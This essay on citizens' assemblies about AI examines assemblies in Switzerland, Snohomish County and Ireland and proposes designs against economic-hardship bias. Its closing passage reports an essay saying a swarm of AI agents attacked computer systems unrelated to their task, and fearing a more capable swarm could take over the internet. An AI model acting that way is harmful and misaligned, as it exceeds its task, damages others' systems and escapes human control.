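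The American event is closer to deliberation about AI risk in one respect, because it asked people in a weak economy to think about a problem 15 years away. They did so for most of a day, even though many of them wanted more help for the economy immediately. This suggests that money worries and bad economic news need not prevent people from considering a distant problem when someone sets aside time for it. However, the participants were unusually interested in politics, and the 2025 deficit had an official estimate, which catastrophic AI risk does not have.

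## What citizens' assemblies on AI have concluded

Since late 2024, groups of ordinary people in Switzerland, the United States and Ireland have deliberated about AI. They called for human oversight and stronger rules on its use, and discussed what should happen to workers it might replace. They accepted that AI would spread and focused on the conditions under which it should. But the organisers mostly asked them how to use AI, not how quickly it should advance, and none of the groups met during a severe slump.

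### Who met, and what they discussed

The Swiss assembly had the most open brief. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. The Federal Statistical Office drew 7,000 addresses at random in French-speaking Switzerland, and 734 people answered a survey about AI. Of these, 177 were willing to take part for four days, and the organisers chose 40 of them in a lottery weighted by age, sex, education and political views. The group met over two weekends in November 2025 and wrote 20 proposals on five issues that the members had chosen, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026).

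The assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, had a narrower task, which was to consider how the county should use AI "to make services more effective and efficient", according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*. Two members of the county council suggested the topic after local journalists reported that officials in the state were using ChatGPT to answer emails and draft policy. Randomly selected residents met for three weekends in spring 2026 and approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. Each proposal needed 80% of the vote to pass.

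National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* says that 40 residents began work in early May, but KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports 29 members. If 11 people dropped out, they may have been those with the least time to spare.

The Irish group was a citizens' jury, a small mini-public. IPPOSI, which brings together patients' groups, scientists and industry, convened 24 people from September to December 2024 to discuss AI in health care. They made 25 recommendations, which included setting up a regulator with the power to license AI systems and punish breaches, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*.

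The one-day Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange of March 2026 was what its organisers called a "stakeholder assembly", not a mini-public. Its 99 participants came from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. People who attend because of their work know things that a random group does not, but they may speak for their employers. The participants called for long-term public investment in AI skills and infrastructure, from which some of their organisations could benefit. University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that they also wanted the British government to set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI, so they evidently did not see their own meeting as a substitute for one.

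### Jobs

The Swiss members made work one of their five issues. They proposed a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and wanted employers' organisations and unions to put some of their funds into retraining. They also suggested adapting unemployment insurance to help people change careers. None of these measures would stop employers from replacing workers, although a levy might discourage it.

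In Spain, by contrast, workers who feared for their jobs wanted to slow new technology but did not support compensation any more than others did. The Swiss members may have differed because few of them feared for their jobs. Very few were unemployed, and most said their households had at least enough money. In the earlier survey, 34% of respondents thought AI was likely to replace or deeply transform their own job within five years.

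In Snohomish, the members voted on a proposal that the county use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace "an entire department or position class". The proposal won 79% of the vote, short of the 80% it needed. If all 29 members voted, 23 supported it, and one more vote would have carried it. The final report still listed it among the proposals with "broad support".

The members had debated the job protection at length. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school and told KNKX that she was "very against AI", said the county could not justify keeping every employee while also paying for a system that did their work. During a recession, falling tax revenue would strengthen that objection, but members who had recently lost a job might care more about the protection. With a margin of one vote, either effect could decide the result.

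The Irish jury said AI in health care "should always work alongside humans, never replacing them". This would protect hospital jobs, but the jury may have been thinking mainly of patients. After learning that an AI tool helps the county's emergency operators decide what to ask callers, some Snohomish members similarly worried that it might one day replace the operators. One said that people in an emergency would want to trust a human mind.

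### Losing control of AI

In a survey taken before the Swiss assembly met, 63% of residents were concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59% were concerned about job losses. The gap was wider when respondents chose up to two priorities for Swiss policy. Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21.3% of all answers, and preventing unemployment and supporting workers received 9.1%. Most people gave two answers, so about 40% of respondents must have chosen the first and about 17% the second.

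The assembly's proposals reverse that order, with four on work and none specifically on systems that escape human control. Members raised loss of control only in their preamble, where they called AI a "good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on its ability to make decisions on its own. They also wanted an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance, and its audits could in principle cover dangerous systems.

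Several explanations are possible. The 40 members may have had different worries from the 734 people surveyed. The speakers may also have drawn the members' attention to other topics. The main lecture covered the history of AI, how it works and the data, computing power and energy it needs, and two members of parliament talked about regulation, data security and Switzerland's digital independence. Or the 40 members may have thought that Switzerland can retrain its own workers but can do little about systems that American or Chinese companies build.

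A financially comfortable group, meeting in ordinary times, gave little space to a danger that many of their neighbours had ranked highly. Money worries could make this more likely, but it can happen without them.

In Snohomish, the members discussed danger mostly in terms of mistakes. One small group proposed that the county stop using any AI system if an audit found an error rate above 15%, and others thought 5% was a better limit. The Irish jury similarly asked for plans to protect patients if an AI system failed. The Snohomish debate suggests that ordinary people can discuss in numbers how much risk to accept. However, nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe the way an auditor can count a system's errors.

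### Questions about use and questions about pace

The Swiss members came closest to judging the pace of AI, saying that it was advancing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics". They concluded that politicians should act without delay, not that AI development should wait. They also wanted lasting public funding for AI research and development in Switzerland, which would speed up at least some AI development.

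EPFL was one of the institutions the members suggested funding. It had hosted the assembly, paid part of the cost and provided the main speaker, so a sceptic might suspect that the setting influenced the proposal. The members gave EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, but people may not notice what a briefing has left out. The proposal could also reflect existing trust in universities. In the survey before the assembly, 57% of respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies.

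The Snohomish assembly recommended that county officials test each new use of AI in a pilot project before introducing it more widely, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. This would slow the adoption of AI in county offices without affecting the companies that develop it.

One member, Hillary Moralez, told KNKX that she had hoped to "stop everything" but now understood that this was "completely not an option". The organisers' question also assumed that the county would use AI, since it asked how the county should use it to improve services. Everett Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* reports that Jillian Youngblood, director of Civic Genius, which ran the assembly, said members "start with a blank page". But Rhodes complained that the facilitators kept cutting short discussion of the environmental effects of data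 centres. Youngblood replied that they had to concentrate on what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to add them as an appendix.

AI companies have sponsored deliberations with similar limits. In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft and four other firms worked with Stanford University on a deliberative poll of 503 people in the United States and India. The poll was about AI agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Someone who thought that companies should not develop more capable agents would have found these questions hard to answer. Participants liked agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical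 or financial ones. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they became more open to the riskier uses if they could approve an action before the agent completed it.

A month earlier, the same laboratory had held a deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law, with 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. The law covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, not systems such as ChatGPT that generate text. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, participants discussed the law's effects on work, health care and housing. The table shows how far each group's question and conclusions addressed the three subjects most relevant here.

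| Group | Main question | Pace of AI | Catastrophic AI risk | Jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swiss assembly | What society and politicians should do about AI | Politicians should act faster | Limits on AI's autonomy, in the preamble only | Levy on job losses, retraining, changes to unemployment insurance |
| Snohomish assembly | How a county should use AI | Pilot projects before wider use | Outside the question | Limit on replacing staff narrowly missed 80% |
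| Irish jury | How to use AI in health care | Outside the question | Outside the question | AI should never replace humans |
| American poll on Colorado's law | How to regulate algorithms that make decisions about people | Outside the question | Outside the question | Algorithms in the workplace |
| Forum on AI agents | How people should use agents | Outside the question | Outside the question | Outside the question |

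We can't infer people's views on the pace of AI development from their views on how AI is used. A participant who wants to approve an agent's payments might be happy for companies to build far more powerful agents, or might want them to stop. We can't learn people's views on pace from a newer assembly either. About 65 residents of Brussels are meeting in autumn 2026 to discuss how the region can make digital technology sustainable, fair and accessible, according to Hannaert (2026), in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*.

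Organisers have avoided the question of AI's pace, but not because citizens are obviously unfit to answer it. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, an online post from August 2026, argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to judging how much risk a society should accept, because this depends on values and does not usually require members to diagnose a technical emergency. How fast AI should advance is partly a question of values, but the answer also depends on how likely a catastrophe is and whether a delay would reduce the danger, and experts disagree about both. Members would have to decide without a settled estimate, unlike the Snohomish members when they discussed error rates.

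In August 2025, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) surveyed Americans about AI. Before asking for their opinions, it told them about the benefits of AI and then about fears that people could use more powerful systems to take down energy grids or seize control of military weapons. Respondents did not discuss the subject with one another, so the survey was not a mini-public.

### Do members change their minds?

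At the end of the Swiss assembly, 39 members filled in a questionnaire. On average, they reported a more favourable view of AI than before, and the change was statistically significant. But there was no control group, so news about AI during the same weeks could have contributed. The members had also just spent four days at a centre for AI research, which may also have influenced their views.

In Snohomish, two members' opposing views became closer. Moralez came to see how AI could help with translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who uses AI every day, said he now thought more about its effects on society and fairness. KNKX's interviews show that such changes happen, but not how common they are.

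Stanford's polls are better designed to measure changes in opinion because, like the Irish study of 2011, they use control groups. In the poll on Colorado's law, the control groups had 273 people from across the United States and 67 from Colorado. The samples limit what the results can show about Colorado in particular, since a result of 50% among 52 participants has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

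In October 2023, Meta and Stanford used the same method in a forum on AI chatbots with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Navigating the Future of AI*). One question was whether people should be allowed to use chatbots to help them form romantic relationships with other humans (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, full report, 2024). The strongest method for measuring changes of opinion has therefore mostly been used on questions about how AI products should behave.

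A field experiment in February 2023 gives a clearer idea of what changes people's minds about AI. Researchers hired Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and first asked them whether governments should use algorithms instead of officials to decide such things as where police patrol, who gets parole and who receives food stamps. They then told each worker whether they had won a task paying $3 or been given one paying $1, and whether an algorithm or a person had decided. In fact, the researchers had assigned everyone at random, and the two tasks were the same.

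Workers read eight comments by experts and judged their tone. Each group's comments were mostly positive about AI, mostly negative about AI, or about fashion. Four to seven days later, what appeared to be a different employer asked the workers for their views again, and 1,502 answered.

Working under an algorithm did not measurably change workers' opinions of AI in government, even among those told that the algorithm had rejected them for the better task. Workers had clearly noticed whether their boss was an algorithm, since those under one were less satisfied and put in less effort. The comments did change opinions. Compared with people who read about fashion, those who read positive comments were 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who read negative comments were 8 points less likely. Opinions on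 using AI for parole hardly changed.

Workers who were initially sceptical became more favourable after reading about AI's advantages, so they were not just looking for confirmation of their existing views. This is encouraging for assemblies because it suggests that people who have had a bad experience with AI can still respond to evidence. But missing out on $2 is much less serious than losing a job, and supporting algorithms in government offices is different from supporting faster AI development. Only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT, and Democrats and Republicans held similar views. People who have since followed years of argument about AI may be harder to persuade.

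Positive comments also had a stronger effect than negative ones. An assembly that gives equal time to both sides could therefore become more favourable to AI, as the Swiss one did. The pattern could be different for catastrophic AI risk, because the negative comments were about problems such as racial discrimination, not disasters.

### How well they deliberated

At the start, some members of the Snohomish assembly did not know what a large language model was, while others worked with AI professionally. Members could question academics, company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, but no county employees, even though they were writing rules for those employees. The county's executive kept its staff away to protect the assembly's independence. Nate Nehring, one of the councillors behind the assembly, had recommended sending staff from the IT department.

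Swiss members gave high marks for respect (10.1 out of 11) and for how well the facilitators took opposing arguments into account (9.7). These scores measure how the discussion felt to members. Finding out whether they understood the opposing arguments would require a test or a close reading of what they said.

*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) cites research finding that mini-publics in general deliberate well, can overcome polarisation and are not easily manipulated by elite framing. They also tend to reach high levels of agreement, but voting rules can make that agreement look greater than it is. In Snohomish, a proposal could pass with 20% of members strongly opposed, but one that slightly more than 20% opposed dropped out of the main list. The 35 approved recommendations do not show how close members came to protecting whole departments from replacement.

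To give everyone a fair hearing, the Swiss organisers ran an exercise on the second day called the "power walk", which made members aware that some people find it easier than others to speak up. But the members had stable finances and voted regularly, so the people most likely to suffer in a downturn were largely missing, and the exercise could not help them be heard.

The wider economy was also fairly calm. American unemployment was 4.5% in November 2025, when the forum on AI agents met, about half the rate in 2010, when AmericaSpeaks held its discussion of the deficit. No group has yet discussed AI during a slump. The Irish and American deliberations of 2010 and 2011 therefore remain the better evidence on how a slump affects discussion, though the AI groups are more useful for learning how people approach the technology.

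## Assembly designs that counter the effects of hardship

Organisers of an assembly on AI during a recession will have no earlier one to copy, but researchers and organisers have tried many remedies for the effects of hardship in assemblies on other subjects, in juries and in health studies. The table pairs each possible distortion with the design features meant to counter it.

| Possible distortion | Design features | Evidence |
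| --- | --- | --- |
| Money worries strain members' attention | Pay, childcare, paid leave, more time | Good that high pay brings people in, weak that it helps them think |
| People in hardship stay away | Quotas for income and employment, recruitment in person | Good for quotas on the traits they count, promising for doorstep visits |
| Money worries crowd out remote dangers | A separate session and witnesses for catastrophic AI risk | Practitioners' advice and one suggestive case |
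| The question or briefing is loaded | Members can widen the question, organisers publish funders and balance the briefings | Practitioners' advice |
| Members treat lost income and dangerous AI as one problem | Separate votes, and packages that combine the two | Reasoning about how votes add up |
| A passing fear decides the vote | A second vote, standing panels, review dates fixed in advance | Follow-up surveys show that it is practicable, not that it corrects a bias |

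### Pay, childcare and time

Paying participants could bring in people who cannot afford to give up several weekends, and it could free them from worrying about bills while they are there. The best evidence on attendance comes from a health study. *Nonrepresentativeness in Population Health Research* (Dutz, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) reports on 882 randomly chosen Chicago households that received a home blood-sampling kit. Each household was randomly assigned an offer of $0, $100 or $500 for returning the sample.

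| Payment | Took part, poorer neighbourhoods | Took part, better-off neighbourhoods | Volunteers from poorer neighbourhoods, if each kind gets half the invitations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 2.2% | 9.7% | 18% |
| $100 | 9.1% | 23.7% | 28% |
| $500 | 27.3% | 31.6% | 46% |

The $100 offer raised participation by 14 percentage points in better-off neighbourhoods but only 7 in poorer ones. Only the $500 offer nearly closed the gap between them. Taking a blood sample is much quicker than attending an assembly, so an assembly might have to pay far more for the same effect.

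Most assemblies pay much less. The British participation charity Involve sets a standard of £150 a weekend in *Inclusive*. Carson and Dienel (2020), in *Financial Compensation for Citizens in Mini-Publics*, give typical rates of A$100 to A$120 a day in Australia and €60 a day at one German institute. They favour paying members but say researchers still need to find out how much payment motivates different groups.

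Austria's "Good Council" paid its members €1,200 a weekend, 12 times what the country's national climate assembly had paid. Marlene Engelhorn, an heiress who campaigns for wealth taxes, convened it in 2024, asking 50 residents to discuss the distribution of wealth over six weekends and to give away €25 million of her inheritance. *Participation in the Good Council* (Haselmayer, 2025) reports that 14.2% of the 10,000 people invited signed up, compared with the usual 5% or so. Even so, the poorest quarter of the population supplied only 60% of its proportionate share of volunteers, while the richest quarter supplied 140%.

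Unemployed people were slightly overrepresented among volunteers for the Good Council. When Haselmayer asked some of the volunteers about their motives, only 8% of the unemployed said that pay did not matter at all, compared with 22% of people in work and 34% of pensioners. This suggests that pay would help to recruit people who lose their jobs in a recession. But everyone invited was offered the same amount, and the council made headlines abroad, so nobody can tell how much the pay increased the response.

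Financial hardship also keeps people off juries. San Francisco raised jury pay from $15 to $100 a day for people on low and moderate incomes who could not otherwise afford to serve. According to the San Francisco Financial Justice Project's *Be The Jury* (2023), 84% of recipients said they could not have served without the money. Their median household income was $38,000, less than a third of the area median. Recipients had some reason to praise the payment, but their incomes show that it reached the people it was meant to help.

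The San Francisco Financial Justice Project also reports that the jurors could concentrate better on the trial. This is weak evidence that pay eases mental strain, especially since the cash payments in Monrovia had no clear effect on mental performance. More time is a more direct remedy, because a member who loses track of the evidence one weekend can go back over it the next. Deliberative processes average 3.7 full days of meetings over 6.6 weeks, according to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *During the assembly*, a guide from DemocracyNext, which promotes assemblies, advises adding a session if members feel they need one. But extra days are hardest for people who work shifts or look after children, so adding them without pay could drive away the people they are meant to help.

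In 14 of Germany's 16 states, employees can take up to five days of paid educational leave a year, and Carson and Dienel report that eight of those states have allowed people to spend it at a mini-public. Unemployed people can apply to their job centre for permission to attend. However, few employees ask for educational leave, and in a recession they might be even more reluctant to ask an employer who is choosing whom to lay off.

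Childcare is a common recommendation, but offering it is not always enough. Linus Strothman, who recruits for German councils by knocking on doors, found that parents were often reluctant to accept it (Strothman and Durrant, 2022, *Putting faith in randomness and personal contact*). They first needed to hear that the assembly wanted the views of someone with small children.

### Reaching people who would stay away

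Organisers usually use an algorithm to select a panel of volunteers that meets set quotas, as *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) describes. Without quotas, better-off people tend to dominate. *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* found that members of Lisbon's assembly, which had no quotas, were more likely to have white-collar jobs and had more formal education.

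Quotas work only if enough people from each group volunteer. For a German assembly on democracy, organisers drew 4,362 names and 250 people accepted. Bürgerrat Demokratie's *Losverfahren* shows that the sample came close to its targets for sex and for most age groups. But only 7% had the most basic school-leaving certificate, against a target of 30%, and 35% had degrees, against a target of 18%. The Good Council had 1,422 volunteers for 50 places, and 126 of them had only compulsory schooling, a group allotted 12 seats. It set quotas for income, employment and seven other traits, and its members differed from the population by an average of only 1.5 percentage points.

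An assembly selected by quotas to match the population can still differ from it in other ways. *The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025) compared the council's members with volunteers who were not chosen and with a sample of the population. The members were more politically engaged and more in favour of redistribution than the public, even though one of the quotas was for opinions on whether wealth was fairly distributed.

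People who volunteer also tend to feel more in control of their lives. *Representative Personalities?* (Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, 2024) measured this among 316 participants in Austrian assemblies about the pandemic, who averaged 3.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.50 in a population survey. Someone who has just lost a job through no fault of their own may feel much less in control, and ordinary quotas would not reveal that such people were missing.

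Bechtold and colleagues tested whether changing the invitation could help. They sent 14,999 people one of three letters at random. A letter stressing that the assembly wanted to hear different voices raised acceptance by about 17% compared with the standard letter, which asked for ideas and solutions. It also attracted people who felt less in control. But the researchers report that it did worse than the standard letter among people who had not finished high school. They seem to have compared this group with everyone who got the standard letter, including graduates, who accept more often anyway. The new letter may therefore not have discouraged people who had not finished high school, but even so, better wording does little to recruit this group, which is the hardest to reach.

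Offering people training can make them less willing to take part. *How Not to Increase Participation in Local Government* found this in a randomised survey experiment about local government committees, and the effect was strongest among the economically disadvantaged. They may have taken the offer as a hint that they were not good enough. An invitation that promises to teach people about AI could have the same effect.

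Recruitment in person looks more promising. Strothman says that visiting people at home almost doubles the response. In one German district, a member of parliament asked for two groups, one chosen with the usual quotas and one chosen by lot and recruited on the doorstep. At the last election, 96% of the quota group had voted, compared with 70% of the doorstep group, which was much closer to the district's turnout. This is one comparison, reported by someone who developed the method. Hallo Bundestag's *Embedding Constituency Days in Politics* describes a plan to use doorstep recruitment in 50 German constituencies, with particular attention to disadvantaged people.

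*Get out to Deliberate*, by Tabero, Khoban and colleagues, describes a stricter test. Before a 2023 climate assembly in Southampton, nine canvassers tried to reach 1,224 households in randomly chosen clusters of addresses, so that the researchers could compare registrations there with those elsewhere. The abstract does not report the result.

The OECD also names commitment from public decision-makers as one of the main reasons people accept invitations and keep attending. A promise that ministers will answer each recommendation costs little and might matter more in a recession, when trust in parliaments falls.

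### Room for catastrophe and a question members can change

If money worries crowd out remote dangers, an assembly can reserve time to discuss those dangers with expert witnesses. Judging by the Swiss assembly, even a common worry, such as loss of control over AI, can drop out of the discussion when nobody is responsible for raising it.

DemocracyNext suggests asking some assembly members to speak for future generations. On AI, one member could speak for people who would never be born if a catastrophe happened, and another for patients who would die waiting for a delayed cure. Assemblies should also hear from witnesses who disagree with one another, since the clearest shifts in opinion in the Irish assembly of 2011 came where its two experts agreed.

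CAST's *Citizens Climate Assemblies* (2021), from a British research centre on climate and society, criticises climate assemblies for treating climate change as a technical problem and their members as "empty vessels". An AI assembly session full of experts runs the same risk. Members could avoid this by choosing some of the witnesses themselves and by discussing how much risk is acceptable, which no expert can settle for them.

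Organisers can also consult the public about the question before the assembly starts. According to Participedia, Southampton's council collected comments on the remit at five public events attended by 75 people. The final question was how the city could have accessible and affordable transport while cutting carbon emissions. It covered both household budgets and a long-term danger, as a question about AI in a recession would have to. But 75 people who turn up to public events are unlikely to include many in hardship, so assembly members should also be able to amend the question after their first weekend.

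The Irish government chose the topic of the national assembly on biodiversity loss and paid for it, but then stepped back from its decisions, as its chair, Aoibhinn Ní Shúilleabháin, explains in *Reflections from the Chair* (Ni Shuilleabhain 2026). Anyone could watch the sessions live. DemocracyNext's *Before the assembly* adds that organisers should disclose who is paying. Disclosure lets critics look for what the assembly's question leaves out, although a sponsor can still choose a narrow question, as the dispute over AmericaSpeaks showed. An AI assembly could go further and have two organisations, one that wants to slow AI and one that wants to speed it up, check the same briefing, and print their objections beside the text.

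### Two problems, two votes

A single yes-or-no vote on slowing AI would mix members' fear of catastrophe with their fear for their jobs. Separate votes on protecting incomes and on the pace of AI would show which problem members want to solve. Members could then choose between a package that slows AI and compensates people who lose income from the delay, and one that speeds AI up and shares the gains with people it displaces. That vote would show what they want once both problems have an answer.

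Suppose an assembly of 100 has four groups.

| Members' main concern | Number | Vote on slowing AI | Choice between the packages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic AI risk | 30 | For | Slow and compensate |
| Losing their own job to AI | 25 | For | Speed up and share gains |
| Losing income that AI investment brings them | 10 | Against | Slow and compensate |
| Getting AI's benefits sooner | 35 | Against | Speed up and share gains |

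Slowing AI wins the simple vote by 55 to 45, but the package that speeds it up wins by 60 to 40, because 25 members wanted secure incomes more than delay. If the two middle groups swapped sizes, slowing AI would lose the simple vote by 40 to 60, but the package that slows it would win by 55 to 45. Voting on packages does not favour either side, but it matters most in a recession, when the two middle groups are likely to be largest.

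A government short of tax revenue could accept a package's recommendation on the pace of AI but drop the compensation, leaving assembly members with an outcome they never chose. Members should therefore also vote on pace assuming that no compensation will be paid, and the assembly's report should print both results. It should also give the full vote count for every proposal, so that readers can see near misses like the one in Snohomish.

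### Waiting for fear to pass

A mass layoff announced just before a vote could frighten members into a decision they would not make a month later. A second vote some weeks later would show whether this had happened. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the effects of a politician's statement had disappeared about two months later, so six to eight weeks seems a reasonable gap to start with. A second vote would not help with fear that lasts as long as the recession.

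Long follow-ups are possible. Disslbacher and colleagues surveyed the Good Council's members eight months after it finished, and Involve followed the members of Britain's climate assembly for two and a half years. But only 56% of the Good Council's members answered the last survey, and those who stay in touch may differ from those who don't. Members would need to be paid to attend a meeting for a second vote, or those with the most pressing problems might not take part.

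Only a standing panel could show how a slump changes people's views, because its members would have given their views before it began. DemocracyNext's *From projects to permanence* argues for permanent assemblies written into law, mainly so that they do not depend on the political will of the moment. For AI, a government could recruit several thousand people now, ask them about jobs and catastrophe every six months, and draw an assembly from them by lot whenever it needs one. Panel members would gradually become better informed than other voters, so the government would need to replace them regularly and compare their answers with those of a fresh sample.

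The assembly can also limit the damage from any mistakes by setting a review date before anyone knows how the economy will look then. It could add triggers that bring the review forward, and these should fit the reason for the policy. Falling unemployment is a good reason to reconsider emergency income support, and it may change how willing people are to pay for a delay in AI development, but it isn't evidence that AI has become safer. New evidence about dangerous capabilities, or about how well developers can control their systems, should trigger a review of the pace of development whatever the unemployment rate.

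### An assembly of 100 in a recession

Suppose that 30% of adults in a country are in hardship: 8% are unemployed, and another 22% have lost a fifth of their household income in the past year or fallen behind on rent or bills. A 100-member assembly reserves 8 places for the first group and 22 for the second. It also sets quotas for age, sex, region, education and views on the pace of AI.

The organisers invite 20,000 people at random, of whom 14,000 are comfortable and 6,000 in hardship. If 5% of the comfortable and 2% of those in hardship accept, as in the earlier example, there are 700 comfortable volunteers for 70 places and 120 volunteers in hardship for 30 places. The chance of getting a place is

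> comfortable: 5% accept × 1 in 10 chosen = 0.5%
>
> in hardship: 2% accept × 1 in 4 chosen = 0.5%

Everyone on the original list therefore has the same 1 in 200 chance overall. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that comes close to this result for many traits at once by estimating how likely each volunteer was to accept. Doorstep visits in poor areas would enlarge the group of 120 and make its members less unusual. The organisers should ask about hardship before they publish the quotas, since volunteers might otherwise exaggerate it to improve their chances.

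The assembly also needs a control group. Comparing members with the volunteers who missed out would require statistical adjustment, as it did for Disslbacher and colleagues, because the quotas make the two groups systematically different. It is simpler to draw three panels of 100 that all meet the quotas and choose one at random to deliberate. The second panel receives the briefings and recordings at home, like the people in Ireland who got only the paper, and the third only answers surveys. The second and third panels need to be paid, since fewer than a quarter of the Good Council's unsuccessful volunteers agreed to join the study. A separate survey of 1,000 adults would show how much all three panels differ from the public.

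| Time | What the members do |
| --- | --- |
| Week 0 | All three panels and the public answer the first survey |
| Week 1, first weekend | Learn how AI works and what caused the recession, amend the question, choose extra witnesses |
| Week 3, second weekend | Half hear about jobs on Saturday and catastrophe on Sunday, half the reverse, then all answer a survey before the halves meet |
| Week 5, third weekend | Mix the halves, examine the costs and benefits of delay, draft packages |
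| Week 7, fourth weekend | Revise the packages, hold the first secret ballot, repeat the survey with all panels |
| Week 14, one day | Hear what has changed, vote again, explain any change of mind |
| One year later | All three panels answer a final survey |

Involve recommends at most seven people per facilitator, so each half would need eight tables. Paying 100 members for nine days would cost €540,000 at the Good Council's rate of €600 a day and €54,000 at the German rate of €60.

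On the ballot, members first say whether the government should protect the incomes of people who lose work, whatever it decides about AI. They then say whether the development of more capable AI systems should be slower, faster or unchanged. Finally, they give a score from 0 to 10 to each of the two packages, to present policy and to any package of their own, and write down their main reason.

Randomly choosing which half of the members hears about jobs first tests whether the order of sessions biases their judgment. By Sunday evening everyone has heard the same evidence, and the order is irrelevant to whether AI should slow down. If a survey then finds that members who heard about jobs first are much more or less favourable to slowing AI than the other half, the order has swayed at least some people, though the result cannot show which half judged better. The same survey could show whether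 those who heard about jobs first learned less about catastrophe.

One assembly could detect only a large effect. With 50 people in each half, the true gap would have to be about 28 percentage points, such as 64% against 36%, for the organisers to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. Because people at the same table influence one another, the gap would have to be even larger. A null result from one assembly would therefore not prove that hardship had no distorting effect. Only 30 members would be in hardship, too few to test whether the order affected them more than the rest. Ten assemblies using the same design could together detect a gap of about 9 points.

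The other two tests of bias fit into the same timetable. Each survey can include questions with known answers, such as what started the recession and whether a proposed pause would switch off existing software. At the second ballot, members who have changed their minds can say whether their first vote was a mistake or their circumstances have changed. Most would still be living through the recession, which is necessary for a fair test of reflection.

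### Does correcting for bias steer the result?

Organisers who try to correct a bias have to decide what an unbiased assembly would look like, and they may build in their own opinion. An organiser who worries about catastrophe will see members talking about rent, conclude that the recession has distracted them, and add a session on catastrophe. That organiser may then count any increase in support for slowing AI as a success. An organiser who thinks the danger is exaggerated could as easily add a session on the cures and economic growth AI could bring, to correct for panic. Both would mean well and could cite a theory of bias to support their choice.

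The Good Council shows how hard it can be to rule this out. Its founder wanted wealth taxes, its volunteers already favoured them, and its members ended up largely agreeing on a tax with a €1 million allowance. Members also learned a lot. Only 14% of the volunteers who were not chosen could say roughly how much wealth the richest 1% owned, and being a member raised that share by about 31 percentage points. Disslbacher and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate what members learned from how the setting may have persuaded them.

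The usual reply is that organisers should balance the procedure and leave the conclusion open. They may give time to neglected subjects, but they must not discount votes they think were driven by fear. They can publish the design, survey questions and method of analysis before the first meeting, so that they cannot redefine bias if they dislike the result. They can also apply each correction in both directions. If they spend a day on catastrophic AI risk, they also spend a day on the harms of delay. If they plan a second vote, they hold it whichever side wins the first.

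This reply works well for the random order of sessions, secret ballots and repeat votes. It is weaker on the agenda, because there is no neutral rule for dividing hours between a small chance of extinction and a large chance of unemployment. Equal time is also a judgment, and it could make a fringe view look respectable. Letting members reallocate the time helps, but if money worries have narrowed their attention, they may cut the session meant to widen it. A reasonable compromise is to set a fixed minimum for each subject and let members allocate the rest of the time.

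Quotas raise the same difficulty. Loughborough University's *People are more likely to trust climate assemblies when those most affected* reports a survey of about 3,000 people in Britain who read about different ways of choosing a climate assembly. They considered the assembly more legitimate when half the places went to the people most affected, such as young people and energy workers, than when all the places were filled at random. Reserving half the seats in an AI assembly for people whose jobs are at risk might therefore be popular. But patients waiting for new treatments and young people who would live longest with the danger could also call themselves the most affected, and choosing among these groups would largely determine the result. If people in hardship make up 30% of the population, giving them 30% of the seats only replaces those who would otherwise have stayed away.

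## Who should set the pace of AI in a crisis

A hundred people can deliberate well, but their conclusions change nothing until somebody with power acts on them. In the United States, company executives and federal officials hold most of that power. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that they meet in private, answer to nobody, and have both financial and political incentives to speed up AI. Public opinion has not stopped them so far. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that in five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. President Trump rejected a slowdown anyway, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

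Citizens' assemblies, elected legislatures or expert agencies could set the pace of AI. In a slump, the assembly members, voters or officials involved would be worried about their own finances.

### What the companies have offered

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

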